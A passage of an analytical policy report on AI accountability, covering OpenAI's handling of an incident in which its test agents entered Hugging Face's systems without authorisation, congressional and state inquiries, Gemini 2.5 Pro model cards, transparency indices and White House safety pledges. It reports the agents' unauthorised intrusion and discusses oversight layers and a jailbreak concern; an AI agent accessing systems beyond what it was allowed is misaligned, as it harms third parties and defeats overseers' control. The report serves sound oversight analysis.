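Casar also complained that OpenAI's reply mentioned earlier events in May and June without describing them. This was slightly unfair, because the technical report describes several of them. But the report doesn't give the total he asked for, and a selection of incidents can't show how common such incidents were.

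OpenAI may have had a good reason not to publish the logs. They contain stolen credentials and methods for breaking into computers, some of which could have helped other attackers. But that does not justify withholding the logs from a committee that can keep them confidential.

### The hearing without OpenAI

Hawley said he had invited Altman to the September hearing and that Altman had declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that it received the invitation on Friday, five days before the hearing. It also said it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. The short notice is a reasonable excuse for Altman, who may have had other commitments, but it doesn't explain why no other OpenAI executive testified.

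As a result, nobody who made the decisions about testing answered questions under oath. Painter could describe what the agents did, but METR had not investigated why OpenAI restarted the tests. Private meetings are a poor substitute for public testimony because the public doesn't know what OpenAI said in them.

The senators spent much of the hearing on who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. Hawley announced a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that negligence and product-liability law might already apply. Criminal hacking laws fit less well because they traditionally require proof that a human intended the act. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking member, raised the concern that companies may never report many similar incidents. These points were useful for writing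 a law but did not settle the disputed facts about the breach.

### Subpoenas, lawsuits and press reports

State officials used compulsory powers before Hawley sent his letter. In early August a group of State attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law" and asked it to preserve its records. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena.

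Alabama wanted all documents related to the breach by 14 September, according to Gizmodo (2026). It also demanded the names of anyone who had raised concerns about the training beforehand. Those people could explain what OpenAI knew, but employees may be less willing to put warnings in writing if they expect their names to end up in a state investigation. After the subpoena, OpenAI promised to share its technical report with the relevant authorities, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. That report, written by the company itself, is much narrower than the documents Alabama demanded.

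Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, Liu reported. The group alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer-access law, and it seeks an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledges that the breach was serious. The company also faces a class action.

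OpenAI admits that its agents entered Hugging Face's systems without authorisation and that the incident should never have happened. These admissions do not by themselves mean that the company broke the law. If a case depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen, the warnings in May and June are likely to be important evidence. A court can order OpenAI to hand over relevant internal records, and the company's witnesses would have to answer under oath.

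Journalists also reported on what OpenAI's staff knew. Blumenthal quoted an employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". On 29 September the *New York Times* reported on internal warnings. In August, House Democrats had asked OpenAI whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such a risk. A written answer would have let readers compare the company's account with these reports.

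### What the Senate questions added

Hawley's letter added few, if any, new facts about the breach. OpenAI had already published the dates behind his main accusation, and METR had published the number of agents. Blumenthal's letter was more informative because he cited the posts on the German website, although outside researchers had found them first.

Congress can't take much credit for METR's investigation either. METR's team arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July, two days before the House subcommittee asked for its briefing and six weeks before the senators wrote, although OpenAI may already have expected questions from Congress.

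METR was also more successful than the lawmakers at getting data. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, but after METR explained in private reports what was unclear or missing, the company invited the team back twice and gave it a more complete set of transcripts. Casar publicly asked for the logs and got none. METR's requests were easier to grant because it could promise confidentiality and name the exact gaps in its data. But METR had to accept OpenAI's limits on what it investigated.

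The senators contributed mainly by asking about the subjects that OpenAI had kept out of METR's investigation. Blumenthal asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had ever rejected or failed to carry out the committee's recommendations. He also asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood any information they requested. These are good questions because the answers would be specific, and METR or committee members could contradict a false one.

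Van Hollen's request could have produced the best evidence, because a federal agency with its own experts might have tested OpenAI's new safeguards instead of reading about them. But he had no evident way to compel OpenAI to agree. Hawley could at least seek a subpoena. As a subcommittee chair, he might need Kim's consent, but Kim told the hearing that voluntary commitments from AI companies were not enough.

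## British lawmakers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and what model cards disclose

When legislators asked about the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI mostly pointed them to documents it had already published. British politicians have asked companies to publish such documents. The government requested developers' safety policies in 2023, before an international summit at Bletchley Park. In 2025 a group of parliamentarians complained that Google had released a powerful model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a model card.

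### The 2023 request and its scores

Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, made the government's request in September 2023. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, including tests for dangerous capabilities, security of model weights, monitoring of misuse and controls on training data. Companies also had to describe their "responsible capability scaling", meaning how they would decide in advance which signs of danger would make them slow or pause their work.

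Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their safety policies on 27 October, the week before the summit, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection joined the list late. Also on 27 October, the government published 42 practices of its own in nine matching categories. It presented them as a guide for readers and wrote that companies were "best placed to determine their applicability".

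Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored company policies against the 42 practices. Their team of 15 gave a company two points for each practice its policy met, one if it "maybe" met the practice and none if it failed. Anthropic scored 82 per cent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48. These percentages are shares of the available points, although the reviewers wrote that no company met more than 82 per cent of best practices. A company that "maybe" met all 42 practices would score 50 per cent without clearly meeting any.

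Anthropic was the only one of the six that had published a capability-scaling policy. Microsoft referred to OpenAI's, which OpenAI hadn't finished. Anthropic lost most of its points on training data, where it seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data. The government could have cleared this up in an exchange of letters.

All six companies followed the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", which the reviewers took as a sign that the practice was too vague. None followed the practices of inviting outsiders to assess training data or preparing for the worst kinds of misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly.

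The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an indefinite pause on progress towards AI smarter than humans, judged the policies more harshly. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares said none of them was close to adequate. Matthew Gray, who read them more closely, pointed out how little there was to judge. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who report security flaws and another offered up to $20,000, and Gray asked whether that difference mattered and whether a company that gave no figure paid more or less. Gray concluded that a reviewer would also have to look at the companies' track records. The percentage scores deserve the same criticism because they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did.

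### What Google promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, the British and South Korean governments announced safety commitments from 16 companies, including Google. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* confirms the date, which some later press reports wrongly give as February. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, contains three paragraphs relevant to the Gemini dispute.

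- Paragraph I: companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it, and should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Paragraph VII: they will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit".
- Paragraph VIII: they will explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

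The companies did not promise to publish test results by any particular date or to name their testers. Their one firm deadline was to publish safety frameworks by a summit in France in early 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, but these included only ten of the 16 original signatories.

### Twenty-two days without a card

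Most of the dates below come from TIME and Google's own documents. The June date comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who later scored that report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a card |
| 3 April | A Google executive says the company has already run safety tests and will publish a card at the full launch |
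| 16 April | Google publishes the first card |
| 28 April | Google expands it to 17 pages, with results on dangerous capabilities |
| 9 May | Google updates it for a newer version of the model |
| 27 June | Google publishes a later report on the model |
| 29 August | Parliamentarians publish their open letter, and Google responds through the press |

The executive was Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini. Doshi said an experimental release lets the company collect feedback from limited use before the full launch. But days earlier Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the model card was still missing.

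The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) contained little information about weapons or hacking risks. Google listed tests under its safety framework among its completed evaluations, but gave no results and promised a report "coming soon". It mentioned no outside testers. For ordinary safety rules, it gave only the change from an older model, such as a fall of 3.6 percentage points in violations on text. That figure doesn't show how often the new model broke the rules, since the rate could have fallen from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent or from 40 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

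The expanded card of 28 April was much better. Google reported results on specific tests and concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. It also wrote that it used "third-party external testers" but didn't name them, so readers could not tell whether they included the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body.

### The letter to Demis Hassabis

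PauseAI UK, a campaign group, organised the open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), and its volunteers emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The press reported that 60 parliamentarians had signed, and the group's website now lists 63. The signatories include MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They did not sign on behalf of a parliamentary committee, so Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had no duty to answer.

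The signatories accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust." They demanded that Google DeepMind treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports on all future models, and state for each release which government agencies and independent groups tested the model and exactly when. The last demand is the best of the three because each named tester could contradict a false answer.

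The letter is a little unfair about what Google had published. The signatories wrote that "only a minimal 'model card'" appeared a month after the release, but the minimal card came out 22 days after the release, and a 17-page version followed at about the one-month mark. They mentioned neither the longer version's results nor the June report. Their complaint about outside testing does apply to both versions.

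Google responded with a statement to reporters, quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). A spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models go through "rigorous safety checks", some by the AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Gemini 2.5 was "no exception", the spokesperson said. A limited search found no formal reply to the parliamentarians, though Google may have answered them privately.

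Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March, though anyone who read only the statement above would probably assume that the institute had tested the model before then. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. It disclosed these names and when it had shared the model in response to a journalist's questions, having left both out of its April card.

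The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing results, which weakens the parliamentarians' complaint about lateness. Google's defence that the release was experimental is also weak, since anyone could use the model. Even if Google deployed the model on 25 March, paragraph I of the text required it only to assess the risks by then, and Doshi said the tests were done.

Paragraph VIII is a better basis for the complaint. Google published nothing about outside testers of this model for a month, then a single phrase, and gave names only in August. Even so, the paragraph doesn't require a company to name its testers or to give an explanation for every model. Google fell well short of what the public would expect from the promise, but the wording is loose enough for Google to claim it complied.

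OpenAI and xAI also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published no report for GPT-4.1, which it called "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published nothing on its safety by late August. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

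Google later published a separate safety-framework report for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists that report in its references. There is no evidence that the letter prompted the report, and Google had already promised in the April model card to publish reports on dangerous capabilities.

### A card and a letter on the same subject

OpenAI told senators in 2024 that a board had to approve models "above a certain capability threshold", but didn't define the threshold. Google's model card of 9 May 2025 is more specific. Google defined one cyberattack threshold as the point where a model cuts the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. It reported that the newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 5 of 8 easy challenges, 13 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google judged the model to be below the threshold, but said it had set off an early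 warning.

| | Google's card of 9 May 2025 | Typical reply to a lawmaker's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | Google | The lawmaker, though the company may skip some |
| How detailed are the results? | Scores for each test, some by level of difficulty | Usually a description of the process, with few results |
| Can outsiders repeat the tests? | Some of them | Rarely |
| Is the text tied to one version? | Mostly. It covers two named versions | Usually not. It covers the company's practice in general |
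| Who can demand a correction? | Anyone can ask, but Google decides | The lawmaker can ask again in public, and a committee may be able to use a subpoena |

A model card's biggest weakness is that the company chooses the questions, which makes omissions hard to notice. When a company skips a question in a senator's letter, anyone with both documents can see it. For example, in the May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google wrote that its own staff did not run open-ended tests on chemical weapons but that its outside testers covered chemistry. It also wrote that it was reporting only its internal results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The card therefore contains no open-ended chemistry results, although it includes scores on multiple-choice chemistry questions.

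Another laboratory could repeat parts of Google's testing but could only approximate the results. Google used some public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and had released its own set of medium-difficulty hacking challenges. But it got 50 other challenges from an outside vendor and relied on experts' judgement for some of the biological questions. It also skipped two of the seven tasks in a public benchmark of AI research skills because they required internet access.

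The May card covers two versions of the model and shows that Google did little testing of the newer one, dated 6 May, for dangerous capabilities. Google repeated some of the hacking tests on it. For biological weapons, AI research and deception, the results table lists "N/A" for the newer version, and Google inferred from the older version's results that it was probably safe too. This may be reasonable for a small update. But the table uses the name "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" for the newer version, while parts of the text use it for the older one, so readers could easily think Google ran all the tests on the newer version.

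Fortune reported that Google also planned to publish a fuller report only "once per model family". One critic objected that versions adapted for particular tasks, such as coding, can behave quite differently from the original model.

Some of the figures changed between April and May. For the March version of the model, the improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro on text rose from 3.6 to 7.0 percentage points, while the improvement on images fell from 4.2 to 0.8. Google said it had improved its tests and that the new figures were not comparable with those in earlier cards. It also corrected its scores on AI research after recalculating them with METR's method. Google disclosed both changes but didn't reprint the April figures, so readers need the old card to see how much they changed.

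Lawmakers would get better answers if they read the model card before writing to the company. A member of Parliament could have asked Google for details the card leaves out: what its outside testers found on chemistry, which version they tested, and when they received it. A reply citing "rigorous safety checks" would not have answered any of these questions.

### What cards leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose about their main models. Like a senator's letter, it starts with questions from outsiders. Seven companies answered for the third edition, in December 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers themselves compiled the information on six others, including Anthropic and xAI.

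*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated the transparency of 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had added companies and, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out, changed the criteria. The new companies can't explain all of it, because companies that had been scored before also lost points. Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37, though Google lost only 6 and Amazon 2. Some companies had also stopped publishing facts they used to disclose.

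Many of the index's points are for disclosures about training data, energy use and economic impact, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its models are the safest. According to the index, companies tend to publish results from many tests, but they often explain too little for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

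A narrower standard, STREAM, covers only tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For example, a report should give the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the scores of human experts and how long the company had to interpret the results before release. A bad test can still score well if the company describes it fully.

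Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped create STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025. The best-documented test in OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The best-documented test in Anthropic's Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and the one in Google's June report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude from the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, a comparison that showed steady progress. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of that test.

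OpenAI reported that o3 and its older o1 model both scored 59 per cent on the same virology test, so o3 appeared to be no better. But OpenAI had asked the models to choose a single correct answer to each question. When the test's developer later required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The developer published that method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have used it, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide differences between models.

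None of the three companies included a sample question, fully described how it had tried to get the best performance out of its model, or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The last omission matters most for a lawmaker, because a company that never writes down what result would have counted as dangerous can call almost any result acceptable.

These scores involve judgement. Only one person initially assessed Google's report, though all three authors then discussed that assessment. Reed and colleagues also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They deliberately chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so their study provides little evidence about the rest of the industry. Newer reports may also be better.

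*Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Among those with model cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card at all. These systems may have good safeguards that their developers never described, but parents and legislators can't learn about them from a card.

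The other paper, *Position: Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), deals with models that anyone can download and modify. It proposes a checklist on which developers would state, among other things, whether they repeated their safety tests after further training and whether a human or another AI model marked the answers. This information is easy to provide and fairly easy to check. But numerical evidence is optional, so a developer could tick the box for a safety test without revealing how the model performed.

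### Reasons to withhold detail

Developers have some good reasons to leave things out. Publishing a test question about the hardest step in making a biological weapon might help a terrorist identify that step. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar point about test transcripts and suggests that companies could redact them or restrict who can read them. Under STREAM, a company can give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met in such cases, so withholding sensitive details this way doesn't count against a company under the standard.

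Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because later models may train on them. This is a good reason to keep most of the questions private, but not every question, since a single example, with the pathogen's name removed if necessary, would help readers understand what a score means.

The prompts and tools that bring out a model's best performance may also be commercially valuable, and a rival could copy them if they were published. An outside reviewer could confirm that the company tried hard enough to bring out that performance without revealing its methods. Google named several of its outside testers to TIME as soon as the letter became news, so it can't have had a strong commercial or security reason for hiding who they were.

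The argument that test methods are still unsettled is harder to dismiss. When the British government published its 42 practices in 2023, it acknowledged that best practice did not yet exist for frontier AI. Google's changing safety scores show how much a result can depend on the test. A company might reasonably fear that critics will treat a rough early number as precise, or hold the company to a threshold it later finds to be wrong. But other researchers can't find faults in a method they haven't seen. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies state in advance what kind of evidence would signal much higher risk, and remain free to revise that statement.

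None of this explains why a company would leave out a margin of error or the published scores of human experts. On the virology test, Google left out the expert scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave, and those two companies left out margins of error, which Google gave. Publishing this information apparently caused no harm.

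## White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and five other companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House, including one to report publicly on significant new models. This was well before anyone complained that safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were missing. In September 2026, eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, six companies signed a much shorter pledge with President Donald Trump, and no law requires companies to keep either set of promises.

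### What the companies promised in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments first. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, followed in September 2023. Apple became the 16th company to join in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies promised "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find out how it can misbehave. People outside the companies could test only some of the other promises.

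| Commitment, in brief | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with outside experts, for risks such as weapons, hacking and self-copying | Partly. An outside tester could confirm taking part, but the companies did not promise to name any |
| 2. Work towards sharing information about dangers with governments and other companies | Partly. Membership of a forum is usually public, but what members tell each other is not |
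| 3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders | No, unless the company lets an auditor in. A known theft would show that the protection had failed |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes. Anyone can look for the scheme and send in a flaw |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and images, and offer a tool that recognises them | Yes. A user can generate an image and run the tool on it |
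| 6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models | Yes, by looking for a report after each release |
| 7. Prioritise research on risks to society | Hardly. A single study might count |
| 8. Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | Hardly. Almost any medical or climate project would count |

O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

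The scope is also unclear. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments cover every later model more powerful than the ones available then. If it means the day of release, they cover only a model more powerful than all its rivals, and a company releasing a weaker one has no obligations under them.

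The difference matters for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a safety report. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4, so OpenAI probably broke its promise under the first reading, provided the release was also "significant", but not under the second. For the companies that joined in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model. That version is clearer and covers a company that is improving quickly but is still behind the leaders.

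The detailed promise on red-teaming covers "major public releases", so it would not have required OpenAI to red-team the internal model behind much of the Hugging Face attack before using that model in a test.

The companies wrote that they "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The commitments have no end date, and the change of president did not cancel them. But the companies did not say whose regulations would count. A company could argue that California's 2025 transparency law has already replaced its promise to publish reports, but not its promise about watermarks.

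### Scoring the promises from public evidence

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into three indicators covering cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

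A company got a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the others. Almost a quarter is a high rate of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attributed it partly to the vague wording of the commitments.

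OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent). Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. The average was 53 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 got no points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure fits their other results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points, and the remaining two companies can only have got one each, so the total is 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17 per cent.

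The next weakest area was rewarding people who report flaws, with an average of 34 per cent. Some individual indicators scored lower. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers did not award it for testimony to Congress alone. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

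### What a zero means

A zero, like the Brennan Center's lowest rating for the election pledge, can mean either a broken promise or missing information.

A company that protects its model weights with excellent security but never writes about it gets a zero, while one with mediocre security and a detailed web page gets the points. The first company might have good security reasons for staying silent. Still, Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described how they control access, so companies can evidently disclose something.

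What we can infer from a zero depends on what the company promised. A reward scheme for reporting flaws is useless if outsiders have never heard of it, so a company with no visible scheme has probably not kept its promise, unless the researchers missed the scheme. The same goes for public reports, because publication is what the company promised. Companies promised these reports in the sixth commitment, and in the first they promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures in the same reports, although Wang and colleagues write that only the sixth included a promise to publish. Companies did not promise to disclose how they secure model weights, so a zero there could easily mean only that they said nothing publicly.

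A company can also score zero because the promise was a poor fit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting weights is an odd promise for a company that hardly develops models. Yet they gave full marks for watermarks and similar labels to companies with no audio or image models, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. The average among the eight companies with such models was 84 per cent.

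High scores also call for some caution. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but such reports also serve as advertising.

Asking companies directly can produce information that a search of public documents can't. When MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress after a year, six answered. A senator could ask the eleven companies that scored no points on protecting model weights whether they have a programme to detect insider threats and when it started. A company could confirm that it has one and give the year without helping anyone steal the weights.

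### The accord of September 2026

Trump signed the second pledge on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. All of these companies except xAI had also signed in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

The press uses two names for the pledge. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Both articles give the same date, signatories and four steps, so they almost certainly describe one document. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred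 term for AI.

Trump published the accord on Truth Social, his social network, as a page of text and a page of signatures. An official transcript would be useful because even short quotations differ, but a search found none. Duball, for example, quotes a promise that models will not access technical systems "in intended ways", presumably a slip for "unintended".

According to Mascellino, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

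1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

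The Hugging Face breach shows why several layers of oversight might help. After the alert of 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A separate team might have overruled them, and a board committee might have asked why agents were using a message board. The break-in began just two weeks after the alert, so an auditor who visited once a year would probably have arrived too late to prevent it, but could still have found out why nobody stopped the test.

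The layers also depend on what the company decides to control. If its only rule is that staff must look at every serious alert within a week, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls work, even if a week is far too long. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may fix this later. Neither Mascellino nor Duball mentions a duty to publish what the auditors find.

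Part of the accord also describes measures that at least one signatory already had. OpenAI's board had a safety committee before the breach, and METR had investigated the agents' behaviour by the end of August. As with the election deepfake pledge signed in Munich, a company could present earlier measures as proof that it is keeping its promise.

### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that the companies understood they had to police themselves. Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Neither the committee nor the overseer would have an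 obvious power to punish a company.

The people involved disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also called it a start. The signatories wrote in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Biden's White House was firmer in 2023, writing that reducing the risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

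The clearest follow-up so far came in December. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Stan lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

These dates improve the accord a good deal, because from 1 January a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have missed a deadline. But signing a contract with an auditor is much easier than passing an audit. An auditor who sees only written policies will learn far less than one who can read the alert logs and interview the people on call.

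### A review with unpublished rules

Separately from the accord, the administration has a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release, under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to give early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The center is the renamed US AI Safety Institute.

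On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to three cabinet secretaries and three other senior officials about the order (Sen. Adam Schiff's office, 2026). The senators were questioning the government, which may know more about a company's safeguards than the company will tell Congress.

Warner and his colleagues wrote because the government had just shown how much power it had over a supposedly voluntary process. According to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a release from Sen. Mark Warner's office, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut the models down for everyone.

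The department cited a security concern that it did not disclose. The concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The department and Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days before the department lifted the restrictions. OpenAI also limited access to its GPT-5.6 model after talking to the administration. Companies that saw this happen may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

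The senators asked for answers to nine questions within 30 days of receipt. Several are directly relevant to safeguards:

- What standards does the government use to decide that a model is a national security risk?
- How does it distinguish an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from an ability that makes a model unacceptably dangerous?
- Can independent experts take part in the testing?
- What legal authority does it have when it tells a company, formally or informally, to change a model, and how does it record such requests?

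If an official asks a company by phone for a stronger filter and the company agrees, there may be no document for Congress to request. The company could then tell a senator that it had strengthened its safeguards without saying why, and could weaken them again once the official lost interest.

But the senators asked mostly about procedure and requested few facts that would show whether a safeguard works. They could have asked how many models the government had reviewed, what flaws it had found and whether the companies had fixed them before release. Some of those answers might have to be secret, but the number of models reviewed probably wouldn't.

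Two Democratic senators wrote again in the autumn, this time about the industry's influence on the review framework. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 6 October that the administration had still not released the framework. It is unclear whether officials answered either letter.

The secrecy makes companies' own statements harder to judge. A company could write to a senator that its newest model "completed the federal pre-release review". Without the framework, the senator can't tell how long the review lasted or whether a model can fail it, even though the statement sounds much more specific than a remark about rigorous testing.

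### Pledge or letter?

| Test | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord | Reply to a lawmaker's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Mixed. Fairly specific on reports and reward schemes, very vague on research | Specific about who checks whom, vague about what counts as working. It now has some dates | Depends on the question. The lawmaker can ask for a number or a name |
| Who could observe it? | Anyone for three of the eight, mainly insiders for most others | Staff, board members and the auditor | Often only insiders, but the lawmaker can ask for documents |
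| Has anyone independent looked? | Yes, but Wang and colleagues used only companies' public documents | The outside auditors are supposed to | Rarely, and usually because a journalist or evaluator was already interested |
| What would a false statement cost? | Mostly bad publicity | The same | Very little if one senator asks, possibly a prosecution if a committee is investigating |
| Could the company change it quietly? | Easily for weight security, hardly for public reports | Probably, unless it names the auditor | Yes, unless it promises to report changes |

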